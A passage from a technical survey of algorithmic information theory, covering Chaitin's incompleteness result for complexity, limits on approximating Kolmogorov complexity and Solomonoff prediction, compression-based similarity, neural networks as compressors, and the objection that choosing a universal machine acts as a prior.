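A longer subroutine would not help, because we could raise the bound. Stating a bound of n takes only on the order of log n bits, so n soon exceeds the length of the whole program. The argument resembles a paradox about "the smallest positive whole number that nobody can define in under twenty words". The phrase itself defines that number in thirteen words.

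The same reasoning rules out a more modest algorithm, one that takes any number n and produces a string with a complexity of at least n. Yet by the earlier counting argument, tossing a coin n + 20 times produces such a string with a probability of more than 99.9999%.

### Chaitin's theorem

Gregory Chaitin, who discovered Kolmogorov complexity independently of Solomonoff and Kolmogorov, applied the argument to mathematical proof. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a computer can list everything that follows from them. Chaitin's theorem states that if everything the system proves about complexity is true, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) exceeds L" for any string x.

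To see why, consider a program that lists the system's proofs until it finds a proof that some string has complexity above n, and then prints that string. The program contains a description of the system, the number n and a few instructions. If n is larger than the length of this program, the program itself is a shorter description of the string than the proof allows. So L is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the system.

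The system can therefore prove statements of the form "K(x) exceeds n" for only finitely many values of n. It can also determine the exact complexity of only finitely many strings, because only finitely many have a complexity of L or less.

Suppose L is 20,000. By counting programs, the system can still prove that more than 99.9% of all million-bit strings have a complexity of at least 999,990. But it cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above 20,000. We could add such a statement as a new axiom, but the axiom would have to contain the string, so the system's description would grow by about as much as the string's complexity. Beyond a certain complexity, we can therefore never prove that a record of coin tosses has no pattern.

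### Approximation from one side

We can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel, giving each more and more steps, and noting the shortest one that has printed x so far. Its length never increases and equals K(x) after a finite time, but we cannot tell when this has happened. Vereshchagin and Vitányi point out that we also never know how close such an approximation is. If we limit the running time of the programs, complexity becomes computable, as the next section explains.

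The estimates of the structure function h(α) and the description length λ(α) also fall as the search finds new sets that contain x. The estimate of M(x) rises as the search finds more programs that print x. The estimated randomness deficiency of x under a given computable distribution rises too, because the deficiency equals a fixed code length minus a complexity that we approach from above.

The best-fit function β(α), the smallest deficiency of x in any set with a complexity of at most α, is harder to approximate. Discovering a shorter description of x can raise our estimate of its deficiency in a known set, while discovering a new set can lower the minimum. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that no algorithm can converge to β from above or from below. Any algorithm that approximates it from below must stay more than n/3 below the true value for some strings of n bits.

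If we knew K(x), we could approach β from above to within a logarithmic error, because β is approximately λ minus K(x). Even then, no algorithm could find the minimal sufficient statistic, the simplest model whose two-part code is as short as possible. Andrei Muchnik proved that if we also knew how complex this model is, we could compute the whole function λ approximately.

Estimates of Solomonoff's predictions also fluctuate. M(0 | x) is the ratio of M(x0) to M(x), and our estimates of both rise as we find more programs. In the earlier example, programs of 5 and 8 bits gave 0 a probability of 8/9, or 0.89. If the search then finds a 4-bit program that continues with a 1, the estimate falls to 8/25, or 0.32. A 3-bit program that continues with a 0 would raise it again, to 40/57, or 0.70. The estimates converge to the true value, but a later one may be worse than an earlier one. Sterkenburg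 credits Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter with the first proof, in 2015, that the predictions are computable only in this weaker sense, "in the limit".

| Quantity | How an algorithm can approach it | What we have if we stop early |
|---|---|---|
| K(x) | From above | A program for x, and so an upper limit on K(x) |
| h(α) and λ(α) | From above | A set that contains x, though perhaps not the best one |
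| Deficiency of x under a given distribution | From below | A minimum amount of evidence against the distribution |
| M(x) | From below | A lower limit on the probability |
| β(α) | Only in the limit | An estimate that may be too high or too low |
| M(0 \| x) | Only in the limit | A prediction with an unknown error |

### Choosing a model before the search is over

We cannot approximate β from above or below, but we can still search for the model that fits best. Vereshchagin and Vitányi compare two methods, both of which run all programs of up to α bits in parallel and collect the sets that contain x. One keeps the set with the shortest two-part code found so far, and the other keeps the set in which x has the smallest apparent deficiency.

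Both methods eventually settle on a set. If we stop early with the two-part code, the true deficiency plus K(x) is at most the length of the current code, up to a constant. The apparent deficiency gives us no upper limit.

Suppose x is the first million binary digits of π, and the only set found so far contains all million-bit strings. Until the search finds a program for π, x looks like a typical member of this set, so its apparent deficiency is near zero, although the true value is almost a million. The two-part code is about a million bits long, which is a correct upper limit but does not rule out a much shorter description of x.

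We can also make sure that each change of model is an improvement. Suppose we switch only when the new two-part code is shorter by at least a certain multiple of log n. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that every such switch reduces the true deficiency if we had already found the shortest program for the old set.

### Putnam's argument

From the 1940s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to develop an inductive logic for calculating how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg quotes Carnap's 1966 view that a machine could not invent new theories but could often calculate the degree of support for a given prediction. Hilary Putnam had argued in 1963 that such a method could not meet two reasonable conditions at once: that it eventually predict well on every sequence a computer can generate, and that a computer be able to carry it out.

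The proof constructs a sequence that defeats a given computable predictor. At each step, we calculate the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and choose a bit with probability 1/2 or less. A computer can generate this sequence because it can run the predictor. The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step, while a predictor that follows the same construction has no loss. If we can calculate the probabilities only to a chosen accuracy, a limit slightly above 1/2 also works.

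Laplace's rule gives heads and tails equal probability on the first toss, so we can choose tails. The rule then gives heads a probability of 1/3, so we choose heads, the less likely outcome. This makes the probabilities equal again, and the sequence alternates between tails and heads forever. A predictor based on Markov chains would soon detect the alternation, but the same construction yields a more complicated sequence that defeats the new predictor.

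The argument applies to every computable method, Bayesian or not. A Bayesian mixture with computable predictions can succeed on every sequence for which it includes a hypothesis, but it includes none for the constructed sequence.

The sequence can be constructed from the predictor's program and a few more instructions, so it is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A computable predictor that succeeds on all sequences with programs of up to n bits must therefore have a description of roughly n bits or more. Failure on one specially constructed sequence may not matter much for predicting the weather, but it matters more in a guessing game against an opponent who has a copy of the predictor's program.

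### Extending the argument to Solomonoff's predictor

Putnam's argument does not apply directly to Solomonoff's predictor, because M is not computable. M does meet a weaker requirement, which is that an algorithm can approach M(x) from below. Sterkenburg shows that the predictions do not meet even this requirement, since no algorithm can approach the predicted probability of a 1 from below after every string.

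1. Begin with a run of ones. A computer can generate an endless run of ones, so the predictor must at some point give the next 1 a probability above 1/2. We approximate its predictions for runs of every length in parallel until one estimate passes 1/2. We can rely on this estimate because it cannot fall again.
2. Place a 0 at that point.
3. Continue with ones. A computer can also generate this string followed by ones forever, so the predicted probability of a 1 must pass 1/2 again. Find such a point and place another 0 there.
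4. Repeat these steps forever.

A computer could generate the resulting sequence, but infinitely often the predictor would assign a probability above 1/2 to a 1 when a 0 came next. Its predictions would not converge, which contradicts Solomonoff's convergence theorem. So no algorithm can approach the predictions from below.

Accepting all predictors that are computable in the limit does not help either. A machine that can consult the halting sequence can run Putnam's original construction against any of them. Each predictor therefore fails on some sequence that such a machine can generate, and another predictor of the same kind succeeds on that sequence. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

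Anyone who wants to use Solomonoff's predictor has to stop the approximation at some point and make a prediction. A computer can carry out this method only if a computable rule decides when to stop, but the result is then a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument provides a computable sequence on which it fails. Sven Neth's dilemma, discussed in a later section, combines this difficulty with the choice of machine. Sterkenburg asks why, if computability does not matter, we should prefer M to a simple Bayesian mixture of all computable measures. This mixture also converges to the true probabilities whenever a computable measure generates the data, and its probabilities, unlike M's, add up to one.

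### Learning a probability law from one sequence

We could try to work out the correct law from the data instead of averaging over all laws with a prior. In *Identification of Probabilities*, Vitányi and Chater (2017) ask when an algorithm can identify the law from a single sequence, partly to understand how children learn language. English speakers learn that "I like to sing" is correct and "I enjoy to sing" is not, although they get little useful correction.

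Vitányi and Chater use a standard of success called identification in the limit. The algorithm guesses a law after each observation. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always makes the same correct guess, but nothing marks that point. They compare this to being told to turn right at the last intersection without knowing which one is last.

When observations are independent, the algorithm checks the first n laws on its list of candidates after n observations. It guesses the earliest one whose probabilities are all within √(ln n / n) of the observed frequencies. This tolerance shrinks to zero, so every wrong law eventually fails, but it shrinks slowly enough that the true law eventually always passes.

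Suppose a coin has a bias of 1/3, and the list contains all fractions, beginning with 1/2 and 1/3. After 100 tosses with 33 heads, the tolerance is 0.21, so 1/2 passes and the algorithm guesses that the coin is fair. After 1,000 tosses with 333 heads, the tolerance is 0.08, so 1/2 fails and the guess changes to 1/3. With probability 1, the algorithm eventually settles on 1/3 for good. But if the true bias were 0.3334, the algorithm would also guess 1/3, and it would typically need about five billion tosses to reject that guess.

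The algorithm uses no prior in sense (b), since it assigns no probabilities to the laws. It still gives priority to laws near the top of the list, but for independent data this affects only how soon it finds the true law. The assumption that the true law is on the list is more important. A similar method works for Markov chains whose long-run frequencies determine a single stable distribution.

When each observation can depend on all earlier ones, frequencies are not enough, so Vitányi and Chater use randomness deficiency instead. A sequence is typical of a law if the deficiencies of its opening segments never exceed some fixed number of bits.

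1. Arrange the list so that every law appears on it infinitely often.
2. After n observations, estimate from below the largest deficiency so far for each of the first n entries.
3. Guess the first entry whose estimated deficiency is smaller than its position on the list.

If the sequence is not typical of a law, the deficiency grows without limit, so each entry for that law eventually fails. If the deficiency never exceeds, for example, 10 bits, an entry for the law at position 3 may fail, but every entry for it above position 10 passes. The algorithm therefore always settles on a law of which the sequence is typical, if the list contains one.

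This law may not be the only one that fits. Suppose one law produces the letter a forever. Under a second law, a fair coin decides between the letter a forever and 1,000 a's followed by b's forever. An endless sequence of a's is typical of both laws. After 1,000 a's, however, the probability that another a will follow is 1 under the first law and only 1/2 under the second. The laws agree again after one more a, but we can construct a similar pair for any number of symbols. Vitányi and Chater conclude that there is in general no reliable way to predict the next symbol when observations depend on one another.

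### Which laws an algorithm can identify

Both methods work if a computer can list the candidate laws, or if it can list everything that is not a candidate. The first condition covers coins whose biases are fractions, laws that a program can compute within a fixed, computable time limit, and the primitive recursive laws, which can be computed using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. But no computer can list all the computable laws and nothing else, because from any list of computable laws that a computer produces, we can construct a computable law that is not on it.

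An earlier version of Vitányi and Chater's paper claimed that an algorithm could identify every computable law. Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*, proved that no algorithm can identify even the bias of every coin whose bias is a computable number.

The frequency of heads approaches the bias of any coin, but approximating the bias does not give a program for the exact number. A frequency near 0.785398 might come from a bias of π/4, a nearby fraction or some other computable number. A program whose first digits match may also stop producing digits later, and no algorithm can always tell whether it will.

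Bienvenu and colleagues prove that no algorithm succeeds even if we demand much less. The algorithm may change its guess forever, as long as the deficiency under its guesses stays below some fixed limit, and it needs to succeed with a probability of only 1% for each computable bias.

1. Consider the probability that the algorithm makes a visible error, which means that the data eventually expose one of its later guesses as a bad fit. Choose a small range of biases in which this probability never rises much above some maximum, and a computable bias in that range for which it is close to the maximum.
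2. For this bias, the algorithm also succeeds with a probability of at least 1%. After any given number of tosses, there are only finitely many laws that it could have guessed.
3. Change the bias very slightly, to a computable value that matches none of these laws. The opening tosses have almost the same probabilities as before, so the algorithm makes the same guesses about as often. But these guesses are now wrong, and later tosses will expose them.
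4. The probability of a visible error therefore rises by almost 1%, which takes it above the supposed maximum.

Bienvenu and colleagues also prove a positive result. There is an algorithm that, on every sequence typical of some computable law, eventually guesses only laws of which the sequence is typical. But the guesses may keep changing, and the deficiencies may grow without limit from one guess to the next.

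A machine that can consult the halting sequence can do better and settle on a single law. It picks the law with the smallest sum of description length and largest deficiency so far. For each law, this sum never falls as more data arrive. If the sum for some law never exceeds 500 bits, no law with a description longer than 500 bits is ever chosen. That leaves finitely many candidates, so the choice eventually stops changing. The rule balances simplicity against fit, as a two-part code does, and requires no list of computable laws, but no ordinary computer can carry it out.

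## Time limits, real compressors and other computable substitutes

Solomonoff suggested in 1964 that complexity could be made computable by counting only programs that finish within a time limit. Later researchers have used ordinary file compressors and trained neural networks in place of the shortest program. These substitutes are all computable, but each loses a guarantee of the ideal theory.

### Charging for time

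Vitányi and Chater define the time-bounded complexity K^t(x) as the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x within t steps. We can compute it by running every program up to roughly the length of x for t steps. In practice this works only for very short strings, because there are about 10^30 candidate programs of 100 bits.

A time limit also means that symmetry of information no longer holds in general, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) point out in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. Suppose x is a pair of large random primes and y is their product. Without a time limit, each contains all the information in the other, because a program can factor y by trying every possibility. With a limit, y is still easy to compute from x, but describing x given y may take many extra bits, because nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to factor large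 numbers.

Levin set no fixed limit and added the cost of time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂(number of steps p takes to print x).

Some computable substitutes for K score a program by its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit. A 100-bit program that takes 2^30 steps scores 130 bits, so a 115-bit program that takes 2^10 steps is better, at 125. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) describes such measures as a popular answer to the uncomputability of K.

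Levin's search procedure finds programs with a low total cost.

1. In phase k, run every program of l bits, for each l up to k, for 2^(k-l) steps.
2. By Kraft's inequality, phase k takes at most 2^k steps in total.
3. A program of l bits that prints x in t steps finishes in about phase l + log₂ t. By then the whole search has taken roughly 2 × 2^l × t steps.

The same search solves any problem whose solutions a computer can check, if t includes the time spent checking. It takes about 2 × 2^l times as long as the best program for the problem, however large the problem is. This multiple is about two million for a 20-bit program and more than 10^30 for a 100-bit program.

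In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used the same trade-off to define the speed prior. In its simplest form, a program of l bits that takes t steps to print x contributes 2^-l / t to the probability of x, rather than the 2^-l it contributes to Solomonoff's M. Together, the programs that need more than T steps contribute at most 1/T, so, unlike with M, we know how large the error can be if we stop every program after T steps.

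The speed prior lacks M's guarantee for patterns that are slow to compute. If a 100-bit program prints the data in t steps, M's total loss is at most about 100 bits, while the speed prior's is at most about 100 + log₂ t. For a million bits of data, this limit is about 140 bits if the program takes n² steps to print n bits. If it takes 2^n steps, the limit is more than a million bits, which is no better than the loss of a predictor that always answers 0.5. Putnam's argument also applies to the speed prior, but the sequence that defeats it is slow to compute because generating it involves running the predictor.

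### Predicting every efficiently generated sequence

Calculating the speed prior's predictions can still take exponential time. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) asked under what conditions a fast algorithm can predict every sequence that a fast program generates.

In this setting, an unknown program of s bits, which may use random numbers, prints a series of n-bit symbols in at most t steps. For each symbol, the predictor has to give a distribution that assigns every event a probability within ε of the true one. It may fail in a fraction δ of the rounds.

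Their main theorem assumes that a fast randomized algorithm can estimate complexity. For every string x and time limit t, the estimate must very probably lie between K(x) and K^t(x), apart from a logarithmic error at the upper end. If such an algorithm exists, a single predictor works for every source of this kind, in time polynomial in t. The number of rounds it needs is about

s × n² / (ε⁶ × δ⁵),

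up to logarithmic factors. If we tell the predictor the total number of rounds in advance, about s / (ε² × δ) are enough, but the running time rises to t raised to a power proportional to 1/δ. Even with unlimited time, no method can manage with fewer than about s/ε² + s/δ rounds. For a 100-bit source with ε and δ both at 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the three figures are 10^13 × n², 100,000 and 11,000.

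The proof starts from a time-limited version of M, the probability that a universal machine fed random bits prints a string x within t steps. Hirahara and Nanashima give the machine most of the history as an extra input, then run random programs until one reproduces the latest stretch, and predict from what it prints next. If that stretch is ten bits long, this takes about 1,000 times a constant attempts. Without the extra input, a program would have to reproduce the whole history, which would take about 2^1000 attempts for a history of 1,000 random bits.

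Longer stretches require a better way of finding suitable programs, which the assumption provides. The assumption also guarantees that describing the stretches one after another, each with the help of the earlier ones, takes only on the order of log t more bits per stretch than describing them all together. This restores a form of the symmetry of information, which otherwise fails under time limits.

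Nobody has proved the assumption. It would follow if the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check, were also easy to solve on average. If true, it would make modern cryptography impossible, because an algorithm that estimates complexity could distinguish the output of a pseudorandom generator from coin tosses. In October 2026, Goldberg and colleagues still treated the assumption as unsettled. They also listed as an open problem whether about s / (ε² × δ) rounds are enough for a predictor that runs in polynomial time for every δ.

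Hirahara and Nanashima's second result, which needs no assumption, shows that a source can be compressed efficiently to near its entropy exactly when its next bits can be predicted efficiently. The result concerns prequential compression, which encodes each block of data using the earlier blocks. For a source that produces N bits, the compression condition is that for every fixed ε above zero, some efficient code of this kind exceeds the source's entropy by at most εN bits on average. The prediction condition is that for every fixed ε above zero, some efficient algorithm predicts the next bit to within ε at all but a fraction ε of the positions.

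With ε at 0.01, the code for a million bits may waste 10,000 bits, and the predictor may be off by 0.01 at 99% of positions and by any amount at the rest. The equivalence holds only for fixed levels of accuracy like this one and for blocks of fixed length. Extending it to longer blocks is an open problem. The proof also gives an explicit predictor that, with a large enough exponent for its running time, succeeds whenever any efficient predictor does. Hirahara and Nanashima expect that a large hidden constant may make it too slow to use.

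### Measuring similarity with a file compressor

Researchers who want results on real files usually replace K with the output length of a compressor such as gzip. One of the main applications is measuring how similar two objects are. The ideal measure is the normalized information distance:

NID(x, y) = max{K(x | y), K(y | x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

It runs from about 0 for objects that contain the same information to about 1 for unrelated ones. For Kolmogorov's two tables of digits, it is 800/3,322, or 0.24.

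*An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) explains that this distance is never larger than any other in a broad class of admissible distances, so it detects any similarity that one of the others detects. But we can approximate the complexities in the fraction only from above, so an estimate of the distance may be too high or too low.

The practical version uses C(x), the length of x after compression, and joins the two files into one file xy:

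NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) - min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

In an example from Hurwitz and colleagues, the strings ababa and babab compress to four bytes each and to five bytes together, which gives a distance of (5 - 4)/4 = 0.25. The string abcefg compresses to five bytes alone and to eight with ababa, which gives a distance of (8 - 4)/5 = 0.80.

Rudi Cilibrasi and Paul Vitányi tested the method in *Clustering by Compression* (2005). One experiment used 16 files: four sequences of mitochondrial DNA, four excerpts from a novel, four pieces of music, two Linux programs and two compiled Java files. They calculated the distance between every pair and fitted a tree to the results. The tree grouped files of the same type together, although the program had no instructions about which features to compare.

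Like the definition of K(x), the calculation uses no prior in any of the three senses. But the choice of compressor determines which similarities affect the distance. For example, gzip can copy only from the preceding 32 kilobytes. If we join a 100-kilobyte file of random data to an exact copy of itself, gzip cannot use the first half to shorten the second, and the distance is near 1 instead of 0.

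Better compression does not always give better distance measurements. Hurwitz and colleagues cite experiments in which language models compressed text well but gave unpredictable results when used to measure distances between texts. A likely reason is that two texts joined end to end look unlike anything in the models' training data.

In their own tests, Hurwitz and colleagues classified files by finding the nearest labelled example. They started with gzip and files joined end to end, then varied the compressor, the way of combining files and the rule for using the compressed lengths. The best combination raised accuracy by 62 percentage points on handwritten digits, 17 on news articles and one on malware. On malware with few training examples, compression beat conventional methods by up to 27 points. Someone using the method on a new kind of data therefore has to make choices that can matter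 more than the formula, and needs labelled examples or knowledge of the data to make them well.

### Inferring causes from single objects

Similarities can also be evidence about causes. Statisticians usually infer causes from correlations across many observations. Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf showed in *Causal Inference Using the Algorithmic Markov Condition* (2010) how to reason about single objects, such as a few texts that share passages. If two objects share a lot of information, one must have influenced the other or both must have a common source.

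Their central rule is that, given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, the object shares no further information with anything it does not influence. This is the algorithmic version of a standard condition in causal statistics, with shared information replacing correlation.

Let x and z be unrelated random strings of a million bits, and let y have a 1 exactly where both have a 1. Then y shares about 311,000 bits of information with each of them, while x and z share almost none with each other. But given y, x and z share about 189,000 bits, because wherever y has a 0, a 1 in x rules out a 1 in z. If y were the source of both strings, or a link in a chain from one to the other, x and z would share no information given y. So the influence must run from x and z to y, provided that x and z are not connected in ways that happen to cancel out.

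With only two variables there is no third object to compare, so Janzing and Schölkopf add the rule that a description of the cause should contain no information about the mechanism that produces the effect. For example, knowing the altitudes of towns doesn't help us work out how temperature falls with altitude. If we treated temperature as the cause, the distribution of temperatures and the rule for getting altitudes from them would usually share information.

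These rules assign no prior probabilities to causal diagrams, but they rest on assumptions about how causes work. They also require us to show that two objects share no information, which we cannot do with K. Janzing and Schölkopf discuss computable replacements for K, but a replacement that misses a shared pattern can make connected objects look independent.

### Neural networks as compressors

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor, encoding a sequence in about as many bits as the predictor's total log loss. Training a language model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

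| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the compressor's own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Network with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

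Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, beat the specialized compressors on images and speech. (The abstract gives lower figures for these, 43.4% and 16.4%.) But its parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and a two-part code has to include them. The small network still beats the standard compressors on text after we add its size, partly because it was trained on the first tenth of the same text. On images and speech, the small network more than doubles the size of the data.

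The sender can avoid transmitting the parameters by sending the training program instead and letting the receiver repeat the training, as in the predictive codes of minimum description length. Neural methods lead the public contests for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia, in which the size of the program counts toward the total. According to Hurwitz and colleagues, the best entry as of September 2026 takes up about 97 megabytes, compared with 323 for gzip. The file's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most about 776 million bits, for a reference machine that works like an ordinary computer.

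Smaller networks can also compete with standard compressors when their parameters count toward the compressed size. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 165 gigabytes of raw text, images and audio to find the best trade-off between size and accuracy. They report compressing a gigabyte of new audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. But the networks did not beat standard compressors on kinds of data missing from their training.

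The advantage also shrinks as recordings become more detailed. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) trained networks on audio and compared them with FLAC. The networks improved on FLAC's compression ratio by an average of 217% at 8 bits per sample and 18% at 16 bits, but did 9% worse at 24 bits. Long and colleagues suggest that much of the extra detail at 24 bits is noise, which FLAC may already encode almost as well as possible. Llama 2, a language model trained on text, beat FLAC in only one of twelve comparisons. Delétang and colleagues had tested speech only at 8 bits, so their result for Chinchilla does not show that text models compress audio well in general.

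### Training a network on random programs

A network can also learn to imitate Solomonoff's predictor directly. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the output. The programs had limits on their length and running time, so the target was a computable approximation to M.

The method works because the predictor with the lowest average log loss on a mixture of sources is the Bayesian mixture, with each source weighted by its share of the training data. If half of the training sequences came from fair coins and half from coins with uniformly distributed biases, a perfectly trained network would give a fourth head a probability of 0.7 after three heads. The composition of the training data would act as the prior, without anyone having to program Bayes's theorem.

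Real networks are not perfectly trained. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculated how much error this can add. Suppose a network's expected total loss exceeds the ideal mixture's by η bits. Its extra squared error, averaged over sources in the proportions of the training data, is at most proportional to η. But for a single source with weight w, the extra error can be on the order of η/w. Under the universal prior, η/w grows exponentially with the complexity of the source.

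Suppose a source has a weight of 2^-20 and always begins with an opening that almost no other source produces. A network that answers 0.5 to the next 10,000 questions after this opening loses about 0.01 bits on average over its training data, because the opening is rare. But its total squared error on this source is about 5,000, compared with at most 13.9 for the ideal mixture. Li and Teng see this as one reason models can do well on average in benchmarks and still fail badly on rare tasks. Their theorems also support adding more examples of important rare tasks to the training data.

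*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only on the output of random computations, then tests it on six simple datasets. The results show that such training can be useful before any real data are available.

Other researchers look for short descriptions in the network itself. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that a suitable penalty on large parameters leads to a two-part code whose length, divided by the shortest possible length, approaches one as tasks become more complex. The proof applies to the network with the lowest penalized loss, which training may not find. Shaw et al. (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tested a related objective on an algorithmic task. The objective favoured a simple solution that generalized well, but standard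 training methods failed to find it from a random start.

Researchers disagree about how far the comparison with Solomonoff induction extends to large language models, whose training data come mostly from people rather than random programs. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, argue that learning to predict large and varied data amounts to approximate Bayesian prediction of Solomonoff's kind. The title of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states the opposite view. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes that transformers and Solomonoff induction are not mathematically equivalent in general, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not automatically apply to transformers. The next section presents an argument that every prediction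 method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. If so, calling a language model an approximation tells us little about how well it will predict.

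## Whether the choice of machine is a prior under another name

Every method based on program length requires choosing a universal machine. Critics argue that this choice acts as a prior, because it favours some hypotheses over others before any data arrive.

### From code lengths to opposite predictions

The objection has three steps.

1. Every code length corresponds to a probability, since a code word of L bits has the weight 2^-L. Preferring shorter descriptions is therefore the same as preferring whatever these weights make more probable.
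2. Every universal machine corresponds to a weighting of hypotheses. By the representation theorem, choosing a machine for Solomonoff's M amounts exactly to choosing prior weights for all semicomputable semimeasures.
3. Different weights can lead to different predictions. For any finite data, some universal machine reverses the prediction of any other.

In the earlier example, a 5-bit program continued the data with a 0 and an 8-bit program continued them with a 1, so a 0 had a probability of 8/9. We can build a machine that swaps the outputs of these two programs and runs all others as before. On that machine, a 1 has a probability of 8/9 given the same data.

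The reversal also works when infinitely many programs contribute. Suppose the data x are 1,000 zeros, and M(x) is 2^-20 on machine U. Machine V prints x followed by ones forever if its first input bit is 0, and runs the rest of the input as U would if the first bit is 1. On V, the probability that the next bit after x is a 1 is at least 1/(1 + 2^-20), or more than 0.999999.

V still satisfies the invariance theorem. It gives every string at least half the probability that U gives it, so its total loss is never more than one bit above U's. V loses only about one bit on the first 1,000 zeros, compared with 20 for U. If the next bit is another 0, V loses about 20 bits on that prediction. Two predictors can therefore have almost the same guarantee for their total loss and still make opposite predictions about the next bit.

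Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls machines like V "gruesome", after an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and somebody has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" predicts that the next one will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue. The green hypothesis looks simpler to us because "green" is a basic word in our language. In a language with "grue" as a basic word, the grue hypothesis would be shorter.

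Solomonoff eventually accepted the objection. According to Sterkenburg, he long regarded the dependence on the machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice. By 2009 he treated the choice of machine as a way to include prior information.

### The search for a natural machine

One reply is that V is artificial and nobody would choose it in good faith. A more natural candidate is binary lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that builds every program out of functions and writes it directly as bits. An interpreter for this language, written in the language itself, is only about 200 bits long.

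But an interpreter's length depends on the language we write it in, and choosing that language raises the same problem. A gruesome machine also isn't always complicated by ordinary standards. To describe V, we describe U and add one short instruction about 1,000 zeros.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller looked for a way to compare machines without choosing one first. His idea is that unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate. For example, a machine with a one-bit program that outputs a particular string of a million random bits can easily imitate an ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate it. Müller turns this idea into a random walk.

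1. Start with any universal machine and feed it a random bit. The machine that has already read this bit behaves like a new machine, which receives the rest of the input.
2. Move to the new machine if it is universal. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, always choose that bit.
3. Repeat this forever. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, the share of time it spent at each machine could serve as that machine's weight.

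Averaging over all machines with these weights would then give each string a probability that did not depend on any one machine. Müller proved that no such stable frequencies exist. He constructed an endless series of universal machines in which each leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. If the chances of leaving the series are 1/4 at the first machine, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, they add up to 1/2, so the walk has a probability of at least 1/2 of never leaving. Müller compares the series to a computer virus that produces slightly modified copies of itself.

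For some smaller sets of machines the walk does settle down, but then someone has to choose the set. We can apply any computable rule for renaming strings to the output of every machine in the set. One such rule swaps a million zeros with a particular record of a million coin tosses. The renamed machines imitate one another exactly as easily as the originals did, so a comparison based on imitation gives no reason to prefer either set, even though which of the two strings is simple depends on the set. Müller argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will be subject to at least this ambiguity.

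His theorem rules out one method but does not prove the more general conclusion, which rests on argument. Someone could still defend a machine on other grounds, such as that it gives familiar physical laws short descriptions. Sterkenburg points out that such a defence would have to go beyond the theory of universal prediction, whose convergence theorem supports all universal machines equally. It would closely resemble a defence of a particular prior.

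### Codes as tools

Followers of Rissanen can reply that a code is a tool for describing data, not a belief. Someone who uses a 20-bit code word for a hypothesis need not believe that its probability is one in a million.

This is a good reply for significance tests and regret bounds, whose guarantees do not depend on anyone believing the weights. It is less helpful for predicting the next bit. After 1,000 zeros, the users of U and V can both say that their code is only a tool, but they would bet on opposite outcomes. Someone who has to bet needs a reason to choose one code over the other. They cannot appeal to simplicity without further argument because, as Sterkenburg explains, calling a string simple relative to a code means that the probabilities corresponding to that code fit the string well.

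So a code can do without a prior in sense (b), because nobody has to assign degrees of belief to hypotheses. But it still implies weights, and with limited data these can determine the prediction.

### Agreement in the long run

Another reply is that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. Bayesians have long defended subjective priors in the same way, relying mainly on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Suppose Ann and Ben have different priors, and Ben gives a positive probability to every event that Ann does. Then, with probability 1 according to Ann's prior, Ben's opinions, including those about the whole infinite future, will approach hers as they observe the same data.

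Any two universal priors satisfy the condition in both directions, because each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. Neth therefore grants that their predictions converge with probability 1 once the priors are normalized.

The convergence can be slow. If a source takes 10,000 bits more to describe on one machine than on another, Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error rises by about 3,470, which allows errors of 0.1 on about 350,000 additional predictions. No finite number of green emeralds is enough for the theorem to justify expecting the next one to be green.

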